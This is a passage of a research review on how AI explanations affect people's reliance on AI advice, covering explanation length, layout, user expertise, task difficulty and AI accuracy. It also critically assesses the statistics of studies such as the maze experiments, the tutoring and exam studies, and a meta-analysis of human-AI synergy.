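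The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and used only two-feature models. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's calculation were again worse at correcting its mistake than people who didn't. With the warning, this difference vanished for the 726-square-foot apartment. For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference fell from about 0.35 to 0.16 and was no longer significant.

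This supports the view that people had failed to notice the unusual rooms, but it does not show that too much information was the reason. A formula that adds $350,000 for each bathroom may also make a high price look justified. If the amount of information were the main cause, showing a formula with eight features should do more harm than showing one with two, but the interaction between visibility and the number of features was not significant in either of the first two experiments (p = 0.07 and 0.13).

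### Longer answers from language models

Language models usually explain their answers in prose. Simply including an explanation can be a disadvantage when the answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

Length can add to this effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people explanations of three lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

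*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the length of a language model's reasoning affects how well people catch errors. The researchers gave 24 people 15 critical-thinking questions, each with a model's answer and reasoning. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged the answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

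| Model's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The researchers had predicted that medium-length answers would work best, which makes the result more credible. But they sorted the 15 answers by word count afterwards instead of writing short, medium and long answers to the same question, so each length group contained different questions. With only seven wrong answers across three groups, one or two easy errors could have produced the peak. Their statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, but it could not separate difficulty from length with so few questions. The answers also ranged only from 42 to 150 words, so the results provide little evidence about the much longer answers that language models often write.

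*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations written by language models help people learn. Participants learned to choose the test that would best narrow down where a fault was in an electrical circuit. They then faced similar problems with water pipes and ordered lists of numbers. Of the 144 people analysed, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read explanations by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts.

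People who read the model-written explanations did no better on any of the three kinds of problem than people who only practised, even though three language models had rated those explanations above the hand-made templates of earlier studies. The models judged the templates to lack depth and context. Two of the three models had also written explanations for the study.

The short expert explanations had no significant benefit across all participants either. But the 56 people who had done best on their first problem scored about one standard deviation higher on the circuit problems with expert explanations than with practice alone or model-written explanations. Ai and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance. The expert explanations also concentrated on the main decision rule, so their advantage may have come from their focus rather than their length. The trial provides stronger evidence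 that ratings by language models do not predict human learning than that shorter explanations teach better.

### Layout

The same reasoning can be easier to check in a different layout. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested four formats for presenting solutions to school maths problems. One was ordinary text. The other three showed the steps as highlighted text, simple program code or a diagram, with controls for moving through the solution. Each of the 125 students checked ten solutions in one format.

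| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text, both at judging whether a solution was correct and at finding the wrong step. No two formats differed significantly in time. Finding the wrong step is the better measure because nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly.

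Every format had the same solution steps, but the interactive versions also summarised the problem and coloured the important quantities, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the arrangement of the steps. It does show that people can check reasoning more accurately even when the solution is no shorter. A study that compares long and short blocks of text may therefore be measuring a problem that a better layout would reduce.

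### Whether there is one best level of complexity

Many researchers expect usefulness to rise with complexity up to a point and then fall. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, report such a "sweet spot". They asked 280 people to rate explanations that named one, two or three features behind a credit-risk prediction. Participants rated the two-feature explanations understandable more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 75% for one feature. The figure for three features was slightly lower than for two.

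When participants rated whether the explanation was detailed enough, the share of positive ratings rose with each added feature, from about 35% for one to 50% for two and 60% for three. Participants also rated simple lists of reasons as more understandable with each added feature, while their ratings of counterfactuals stayed about the same and their ratings of counterfactuals with an extra "even if" clause fell. The peak at two features is therefore partly an average of different patterns, and it describes people's opinions rather than their performance.

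*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that the best explanation length can vary. Participants decided whether to accept answers from a question-answering system that was right half the time. They either read or heard an explanation, which was either one sentence from Wikipedia or the whole passage around it. Each combination had 75 participants.

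The passage worked better than the sentence when people read them, but worse when they listened. Readers could skip ahead or go back, while listeners had to follow the passage for 30 to 40 seconds at the speed of the recording. The researchers predicted before the experiment that the passage would be more useful on a screen than aloud, and this difference was significant.

Most of these results fit a simple trade-off, in which extra detail helps if the task requires it but takes time and attention. The best level of detail is the point beyond which adding more is no longer worth the time and attention. Listening and time limits make detail harder to take in, so they should favour shorter explanations, while tasks that depend on more of the model's workings should favour longer ones. Users' expertise can change both how much a detail helps and how much time and attention it takes.

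This account is hard to disprove if the peak can be anywhere. When a study finds that usefulness only rises or only falls with complexity, the peak may lie outside the range tested. Experiments with two levels, such as the comparison of two and eight features, cannot reveal a peak between them. Researchers can test the account by predicting which way a condition will move the peak, as González and colleagues in effect did for listening.

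Some outcomes may not peak at any useful level of complexity. In the experiments with aliens, people generally took longer when explanations were more complex. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, whether or not those answers were more accurate. A designer who chose the length that produced the most confidence could therefore make wrong answers more convincing.

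*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) calls for experiments on how many example cases to show users of models for tabular data, in the hope of finding a counterpart to the psychologist George Miller's rule that people can hold seven items, give or take two, in working memory. Such experiments would be valuable, but a single number is unlikely to suit every task. Even within the alien rule sets, one new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines.

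## Who the users are and what they know

Researchers use the word "expertise" for three kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others. A loan officer with twenty years of experience has *knowledge of the subject*, such as what usually makes borrowers default. A data scientist at the same bank has *knowledge of AI*, and understands that a feature attribution describes the model, not the causes of default. Most applications are new to the loan officer, but she has *familiarity with the particular case* when she remembers an applicant's previous loan.

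People who know the subject can check an explanation. If an attribution counts six years in the same job against an applicant, an experienced officer may find this odd and look at the decision again. But this knowledge can also make them dismiss good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that people who know a subject trust and follow AI advice less, and that professional forecasters lost accuracy this way. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), expert players in a question-answering contest wrongly rejected the AI's help more often (3.9%) than they wrongly accepted it (1.7%).

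A user who already knows the answer to a case may not need an explanation, because she can compare her answer with the AI's. Reading the explanation then takes extra time and might even lead her to abandon a correct answer.

Knowledge of AI should help people understand an explanation, but it can also lead them to infer more from it than it supports. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* describes an earlier study in which people with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. *Explain it Like I'm Me* (Khadar, Timma and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which even data scientists used explanations to justify a model's outputs instead of scrutinising them.

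People with different kinds of knowledge also want different explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 36 users of a tool that builds machine-learning models automatically. Users who knew the subject but not machine learning preferred a simple approximation of the whole model, while machine-learning experts wanted to inspect the steps the tool took to build the model.

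### Exam problems that people could or could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured familiarity separately for each problem. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether the language model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem, because people who can check the answer themselves don't depend on the explanation. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

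The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other four groups each also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, or arguments both for and against it. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they correctly judged whether the AI's answer was right.

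| Explanation | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **80.0%** | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | **58.9%** |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | **64.0%** | 56.7% |

Accuracy was highest without an explanation among people who said they knew the answer, but lowest without one among those who could not solve the problem. So familiarity seems to reverse the effect of explanations, which makes sense if people who know the answer don't need help.

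The type of explanation mattered too. When people could not solve the problem and had no explanation, 54.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong. This fell to 43.9% with reasoning traces, but only to 53.6% with one-sided arguments for the answer.

The evidence for a reversal is weak, however, because some of the groups are very small. Based on the reported percentages, the first column includes about 35 judgements without an explanation, but only 11 with a reasoning trace and 13 with arguments for and against. Two more correct judgements with traces would have closed the gap. The last column has more data, but the 12-point advantage of traces over no explanation is only about 1.5 standard errors, and even that overstates the precision because it treats several judgements by one person as independent. The benefit of arguments for and against in the middle column is somewhat more convincing,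 at more than two standard errors, although it is one of many possible comparisons.

Participants also reported their own familiarity, which the researchers could not assign. By the same calculation, people in the group without explanations said they knew the answer to about 18% of the problems, compared with less than 6% in the group with reasoning traces. The groups may have differed by chance, or reading long traces on earlier problems may have made people less sure. Only people who claimed to know the answer had to write it down before seeing the AI's, so the first column differs from the others in procedure as well as in knowledge.

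### When the experts also do a different task

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Everyone judged 32 cases, predicting each one before and after seeing a model's prediction, which came with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

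The journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, evaluates explanations by whether they help people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain and trust it to the right degree. Many kinds of explanation helped with none of these on tasks people knew little about. On more familiar tasks, explanations that showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction did better.

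Explanations thus helped least where people knew least, whereas in the exam study they seemed to help people who could not solve the problem. These findings may both hold if people need some knowledge to use an explanation. The high-school graduates had studied physics and chemistry, so they could follow a solution they could not have produced. An attribution that names the elevation of a forest means little to someone who doesn't know where spruces grow. Explanations may therefore help most when people can understand them but still need them. The fault-finding experiment by Ai and colleagues fits this idea, since short expert explanations helped only the people who had done best on their first problem. But none of these studies tested the idea directly, and they measured different outcomes.

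Wang and Yin's comparison also cannot isolate the effect of expertise, because the two groups did different tasks. Predicting reoffending and predicting forest cover differ in their features, their models and how predictable the outcome is. And people who feel they know about crime may not be good at predicting who will reoffend.

The same problem affects a study that did recruit professionals. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested models that first identify human-named concepts, such as "plaque" in a skin image or the total of a player's cards in blackjack, and then use them to reach a decision. Most participants could change a concept and see whether the model's decision changed.

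Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images, and 104 lay people each played 15 games of blackjack. Clinicians agreed with the model on 78% of the images where they had changed a concept and 82% of the others. For blackjack players, the figures were 87% and 77% of moves. These results don't by themselves show that exploring a model makes experts more sceptical and novices more trusting, because the two groups also did different tasks.

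But the two halves of the study differ in almost everything else. The skin model was right on 70% of the images, while the two blackjack models scored 99% and 81% on their test data. Participants also chose when to change a concept, and clinicians seem to have done so more often when they disagreed with the model. The model's initial diagnosis matched the clinicians' final one on 66% of the images where they changed a concept, compared with 82% of the others. The difference among clinicians is tiny anyway, since they changed concepts on just 32 images.

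All 12 clinicians were given explanations, so there was no comparison group of experts without them. The blackjack half of the study did have such a group, and showing people the concepts raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one. The study doesn't show whether clinicians would have gained more or less than the blackjack participants.

### Experts and novices on the same task

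Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, avoided this problem by giving experts and non-experts the same birds to identify. Expert birdwatchers know about habitats, migration and the differences between males and females, so they can judge the AI's answer using knowledge its explanation leaves out. The 136 participants identified each bird alone, then again with the AI's advice and an explanation, which was sometimes wrong even when the advice was right. Expertise and incorrect explanations both affected how participants relied on the AI and how well they did with it. According to a later summary in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), non-experts were more prone to overreliance.

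Other research is less consistent. Morrison and colleagues mention an online chess experiment in which more skilled players trusted the AI less, but also a manufacturing study in which more expert workers accepted explanations more readily. In the stock-picking experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), the AI seemed to sway people with less investment expertise more easily. That analysis was exploratory, and the experiment varied how far the AI personalised its advice rather than whether it explained the advice.

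Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. They recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 workers from Prolific to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example by crediting effort rather than talent. After a short training module, everyone judged 20 examples with each of five displays: no AI, the AI's verdict alone, or its verdict with a written reason, highlighted words, or both. The AI was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often people were wrong when the AI was wrong and when it was right.

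| Display | AI wrong: tutors | AI wrong: crowd workers | AI right: tutors | AI right: crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and written reason | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Verdict and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict and both | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

The crowd workers followed the AI more, so they made more mistakes when it was wrong and fewer when it was right. The researchers count every error on a case the AI got wrong as overreliance. But people got about half of these cases wrong without any AI, so many of the errors were probably not caused by its advice.

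The AI was usually right, so following it improved accuracy. Averaged over all five displays, crowd workers were right 74.7% of the time and tutors 71.2%. The crowd workers' advantage depends on the AI's accuracy. If both groups kept the error rates in the "verdict only" row, they would be equally accurate with an AI that was right about 57% of the time, and the tutors would be more accurate if the AI were right less often than that.

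These results concern the AI's advice more than its explanations. Adding both kinds of explanation to the AI's verdict raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points in each group, from 70.3% to 72.9% for tutors and from 74.2% to 76.8% for crowd workers. Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy across all participants. Written reasons made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, written reasons raised the error rate by 9 percentage points for tutors and 4 for crowd workers. The increase may have been smaller for crowd workers because they were already following the AI most of the time.

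The study also shows that professional background is a poor measure of expertise. Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the crowd workers 71.4%, which was not a significant difference. The tutors were more reluctant to take advice even though they were no better at the task. Their training may have made them more confident, but they were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), so the study cannot show that training caused their reluctance.

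### Experience with AI

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, adding text to charts about a model raised trust more among frequent AI users, but less among people with more experience using explanation tools. Across all 128 participants, the text raised ratings of understanding by an average of 0.35 points on a five-point scale and ratings of trust by 0.26. Each step up the scale for experience with explanation tools reduced the gain in understanding by 0.16 points and the gain in trust by 0.13.

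Both patterns could be real. Frequent AI users may be more willing to believe text written by a language model, while people who already know how to read the charts learn less from it. Frequent users of explanation tools also seem to have given higher ratings overall, which left less room for their ratings to rise on a five-point scale.

These analyses were exploratory, though, and the measures are doubtful. Only about six of the 128 participants used AI less than once a week, so the first result mostly compares regular users with more frequent ones. 59% said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for an online sample with no technical requirement. Some may have counted asking a chatbot to explain something.

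*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) also found that novices rated explanations more positively than experts did, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Experts complained more about missing detail, so their lower ratings may mean that they noticed gaps, not that the explanations helped them less.

### Studies that found little effect of personal traits

If knowledge and experience matter this much, studies that measure many personal traits should detect their effects. Khadar and colleagues gave 149 people questionnaires on personality, demographics and experience with AI, and a ten-question quiz about machine learning. Participants predicted whether eight people in an old census earned more than $50,000 a year, then repeated the predictions with help from a model and a chart showing how much each feature contributed. The researchers chose cases that were difficult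 for the model, which was right on half of them.

Linear models that used one group of traits at a time showed no clear link between those traits and any of the five outcomes, which included changes in people's predictions, their trust and how often they relied on the AI inappropriately. The closest was a borderline effect of gender on trust. When the researchers combined groups of traits, confidence in the AI was 0.1 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 6, for each extra correct answer on the quiz.

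The researchers found additional links using more flexible models that allow curved relationships. For example, people with higher quiz scores less often relied on the AI inappropriately. But that relationship was linear, and it was not significant in the earlier linear model for the same outcome, so the result depends on the choice of statistical method. The researchers also tested many traits, outcomes and combinations of traits, so some links would probably reach significance by chance.

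Nimmo and colleagues had participants spend twenty minutes classifying hate speech with help from an AI. They found that personality, demographics and prior experience had no significant relation to how people used the explanations, and warned of a "rabbit hole of personalization". Some older studies found that knowledge of AI or of the subject improves people's use of explanations, while others found no effect.

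These null results are a good reason to doubt that a bank could use a personality questionnaire to choose the right explanation for a loan officer. They are much weaker evidence about whether knowledge moderates the effect of explanations. In Khadar and colleagues' experiment, everyone who had help from the model also saw an explanation, so the effect of the explanation cannot be separated from that of the advice. The experiment also excluded anyone who scored below 50% on the quiz, which removed the people who knew least about AI. With 149 participants, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.23 or stronger.

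Poor measures of knowledge could also hide a real effect. People's ratings of their own experience with machine learning correlated strongly with their estimates of the hours they had spent on it (0.83) but only weakly with their quiz scores (0.29). Self-reported experience may therefore be a poor measure of what people know.

### What studies of crowd workers can show

The tutoring study suggests that researchers can sometimes rely on lay people and crowd workers, as they usually do. After brief training on a narrow task, crowd workers were as accurate as professionals and gained about as much from explanations. But they followed the AI more often, so a study that recruits only crowd workers may overstate how much good advice would help professionals and how much bad advice would harm them.

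Crowd workers are a worse substitute for professionals when a task takes years to learn. If an explanation of a skin diagnosis doesn't help them, they may have been unable to understand it, and a dermatologist might still use it to catch an error. Conversely, an explanation that helps crowd workers because they know nothing about a case may be useless to a professional who recognises it immediately.

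The exam study shows how much this could matter. Averaged over all problems, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with reasoning traces and 53.8% without an explanation. But if the percentages for each level of familiarity were exact, a group that knew 70% of the answers and could not solve the rest would be less accurate with traces, falling from about 70% to 62%. Traces would help only groups that knew fewer than about 43% of the answers. That threshold is very uncertain because the numbers of judgements were small, but a study that used only crowd participants and difficult problems would not reveal that it existed.

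## How hard the task is, and how good the AI is

Task difficulty, like the user's knowledge, matters because it affects whether people need an explanation at all. The AI's accuracy matters because many explanations make people agree with the AI more often, which is good only if the AI is usually right.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that when an AI gives people an answer, they weigh effort against benefits, often without noticing. They can accept the answer with no effort, solve the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. On this account, explanations reduce overreliance (accepting wrong AI answers) when they make checking worthwhile for people who would otherwise accept the answer.

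Suppose a right answer is worth 300 seconds of effort to someone solving mazes with an AI that is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer takes no time but loses 20% of that value, or 60 seconds per maze on average. So solving or checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 60 seconds. When a check shows the AI is wrong, the person still has to solve the maze, which adds 20% of the solving time on average.

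| Maze and explanation | Time to solve alone | Average time to check | Best choice without explanation | Best choice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, path drawn on the maze | 10 s | 5 + 2 = 7 s | Solve | Check |
| Hard, path drawn on the maze | 120 s | 15 + 24 = 39 s | Accept | Check |
| Hard, path written out in words | 120 s | 90 + 24 = 114 s | Accept | Accept |

Only the path drawn on the hard maze prevents overreliance. People catch the AI's mistakes on the easy maze even without an explanation, and written directions take too long to follow. The account therefore predicts that explanations reduce overreliance more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use.

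It also implies that people will check a more accurate AI less. If the AI is right 95% of the time, people who accept its answers lose an average of only 15 seconds per maze. Checking the hard maze takes 15 + 6 = 21 seconds, so people should accept the answer even when they can see the path.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance because checking the AI's answer took about as much effort as doing the task. In one of them, people judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. Estimating the content of each ingredient and adding them up was about as much work as estimating the whole meal.

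### The maze experiments

To test these predictions, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the true exit of a maze among four candidates. Easy mazes had 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the second study, another 170 people got the path in words ("left, up, right").

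The table compares how often people accepted wrong answers. The estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, and the last column converts them into odds ratios.

| Mazes | Comparison | Estimate (95% interval) | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No explanation against highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 times as high |
| Medium | No explanation against highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 times as high |
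| Hard | No explanation against highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 times as high |
| Medium | Written directions against highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 times as high |
| Hard | Written directions against highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 times as high |

On hard mazes, the highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance on the AI, and it did so again in a later study with 114 new participants (an estimate of 2.47). Written directions were no better than no explanation at any level of difficulty. This is good evidence for the second prediction, because both formats described the same path. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had randomly assigned people to the two formats instead of recruiting the second group later.

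The evidence that difficulty changes the effect is weaker. The interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include the estimate for hard ones, and the researchers analysed the hard mazes separately without comparing the two effects directly. People rarely accepted wrong answers on easy mazes even without an explanation, so there was little overreliance to reduce.

People were probably more accurate than the AI on easy mazes and less accurate on at least some of the harder ones. The AI's accuracy was fixed at 80%, while people's accuracy across all maze sizes was 83.5% in pilot studies. The researchers kept easy mazes only if all six people in a pre-test had solved them.

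Two smaller studies support the account. In one, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In the other, 76 people could give up some pay to work with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

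Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried to test similar ideas with questions about Wikipedia articles, using one paragraph as the easy version and five as the hard one. They saw no large effect and stopped two preregistered studies early. They think people could skim five paragraphs almost as easily as one, and many participants said they skimmed. That explanation is plausible, but anyone can explain away a failed prediction by deciding afterwards that the task was too easy. Researchers could avoid this by first measuring how long people take to solve each task alone and to check an answer using the explanation.

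### Whether an explanation lets people verify the answer

The highlighted path through the maze is an unusual explanation because it can prove that the answer is right. Anyone who follows it to the exit without crossing a wall knows that the exit is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely improve decisions because most of them don't allow this kind of check.

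Their argument concerns *human-AI synergy*, which is the performance of a person and an AI together minus that of the better of the two alone. It has four premises:

1. Synergy is positive only if the person can tell, case by case, when to accept the AI's answer.
2. In a single decision, an explanation helps with this only if it makes the answer easier to verify.
3. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which seldom settles whether the answer is right.
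4. In many tasks, nobody can verify the answer when making the decision. For example, no explanation can prove that a defendant will reoffend.

Explanations will therefore rarely produce positive synergy. The third premise rests on two common situations. A model may have a credible reason for a wrong answer. For example, it may call a film review positive because of the praise at the start and overlook the damning conclusion. It may also have a bad reason for a right answer. People may then reject the answer, and even if they don't, they have to solve the problem from scratch.

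The same kind of explanation can therefore work in one task and fail in another. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but highlighted words in a film review aren't enough to confirm whether the reviewer liked the film. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that the exit is correct, regardless of how the AI found it.

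The second premise is the easiest to challenge. An explanation can expose a mistake without verifying anything, such as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept that this happens but consider such obvious errors rare. They also say verification can be partial, so a drawing of 90% of the path might still save enough effort to help.

One paper sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. Of the 24 tasks where they did not, 21 showed no positive synergy, and in the other three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. All five tasks where the explanations did allow verification showed positive synergy.

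This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known. One of the five successes, the quiz experiment, is also doubtful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Fok and Weld helped write, had listed it among the experiments in which the AI would have done better alone.

### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

A newer experiment allows a partial test. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and a third group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more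 research. The table shows how often they used the verdict.

| AI's verdict | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Incorrect | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| High certainty | 65.6% | 57.9% | 64.5% |
| Low certainty | 50.0% | 45.7% | 43.8% |

In all three groups, people used correct verdicts about 37 to 39 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, so the explanations hardly changed how well people told the two apart. People also used verdicts more often when the AI was more certain, but neither the AI's correctness nor its certainty significantly changed the effect of the explanations.

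This fits the verification argument if people were using the documents to check the verdicts. They named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than any other source. The explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since 83% of the group without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with explanations. An explanation that quotes the evidence may save people work without improving their decisions.

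However, everyone could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped or what effect the explanations would have had without them. It also can't measure synergy, because people who chose to do more research never gave a verdict of their own.

### The effect of agreeing with the AI more often

Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. If the task is a yes-or-no decision, anyone who rejects the AI's answer gives the opposite one. Accepting a right answer therefore gains a correct decision, while accepting a wrong one loses a correct decision. If *p* is the AI's accuracy:

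change in team accuracy = *p* × rise in acceptance of right answers − (1 − *p*) × rise in acceptance of wrong answers

If the AI is right 90% of the time, this gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. If it is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel to 0. The table compares this explanation with one that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

| AI accuracy | Acceptance of all answers rises by 10 points | Acceptance of right answers rises by 5 points and of wrong answers falls by 5 |
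|---|---|---|
| 90% | +8 | +5 |
| 70% | +4 | +5 |
| 50% | 0 | +5 |
| 30% | −4 | +5 |

If three teams tested the first explanation at different levels of AI accuracy, one could report that it helps, another that it does nothing and the third that it does harm, even though it changed people's behaviour in the same way each time. The second explanation adds 5 points at every level of accuracy, but a study with a very accurate AI would wrongly favour the first.

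The tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates how an AI's accuracy could determine whether explanations help. Written reasons reduced the tutors' error rate by 5 percentage points when the AI was right and increased it by 9 when the AI was wrong. The experiment's AI was right 80% of the time, so the reasons reduced errors overall by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 9 = 2.2 points. With an AI that was right half the time, they would increase errors by 2 points. This assumes that tutors would react to the reasons in the same way, although they might become more suspicious of a less accurate AI.

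The balance also changes when a task has more than two possible answers, because people who reject a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. If they find the right answer half the time and the AI is right 50% of the time, accepting its answers 10 percentage points more often raises accuracy by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 points.

A team may become more accurate and still be less accurate than the AI alone. If an AI is right 90% of the time and people accept 80% of its answers instead of 70%, team accuracy rises from 66% to 74%. They would have scored 90% by accepting every answer.

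### Matching the accuracy of people and AI

Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. The table shows four of their examples.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% correct | 74.6% correct |
| Predicting income | 65% correct | 75% correct | 73% correct |
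| Judging nutrition | 46% correct | 75% correct | 74% correct |
| Estimating apartment prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

In each case, people made better decisions with the AI's help, but the AI would have done better alone. Anything that made people follow it more closely would therefore have looked like an improvement, including an explanation that didn't help them recognise the AI's mistakes.

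Bansal and colleagues selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The comparison condition was demanding because it showed participants the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave written arguments for the logic questions.

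People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly increase this advantage compared with showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. This agrees with what the fake-review and income studies found about how explanations affect behaviour, even though the headline results seem to conflict.

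In a pilot study with beer reviews, highlighting words increased people's reliance on the AI's wrong answers, but the increase was smaller when the highlights covered both the positive and the negative reading than when they covered only the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues later tested an adaptive version that showed both sides only when the AI had low confidence, but it did not significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations.

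### A meta-analysis of people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, examined relative accuracy across many more studies. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, then followed citations to and from the papers that qualified. Each paper had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, in enough detail to calculate an effect size. The initial search returned 5,126 papers, and the final review included 74, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

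They measured synergy with Hedges' *g*, a standardised mean difference corrected for small samples. Positive values mean that people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone.

| Experiments | Synergy (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
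| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

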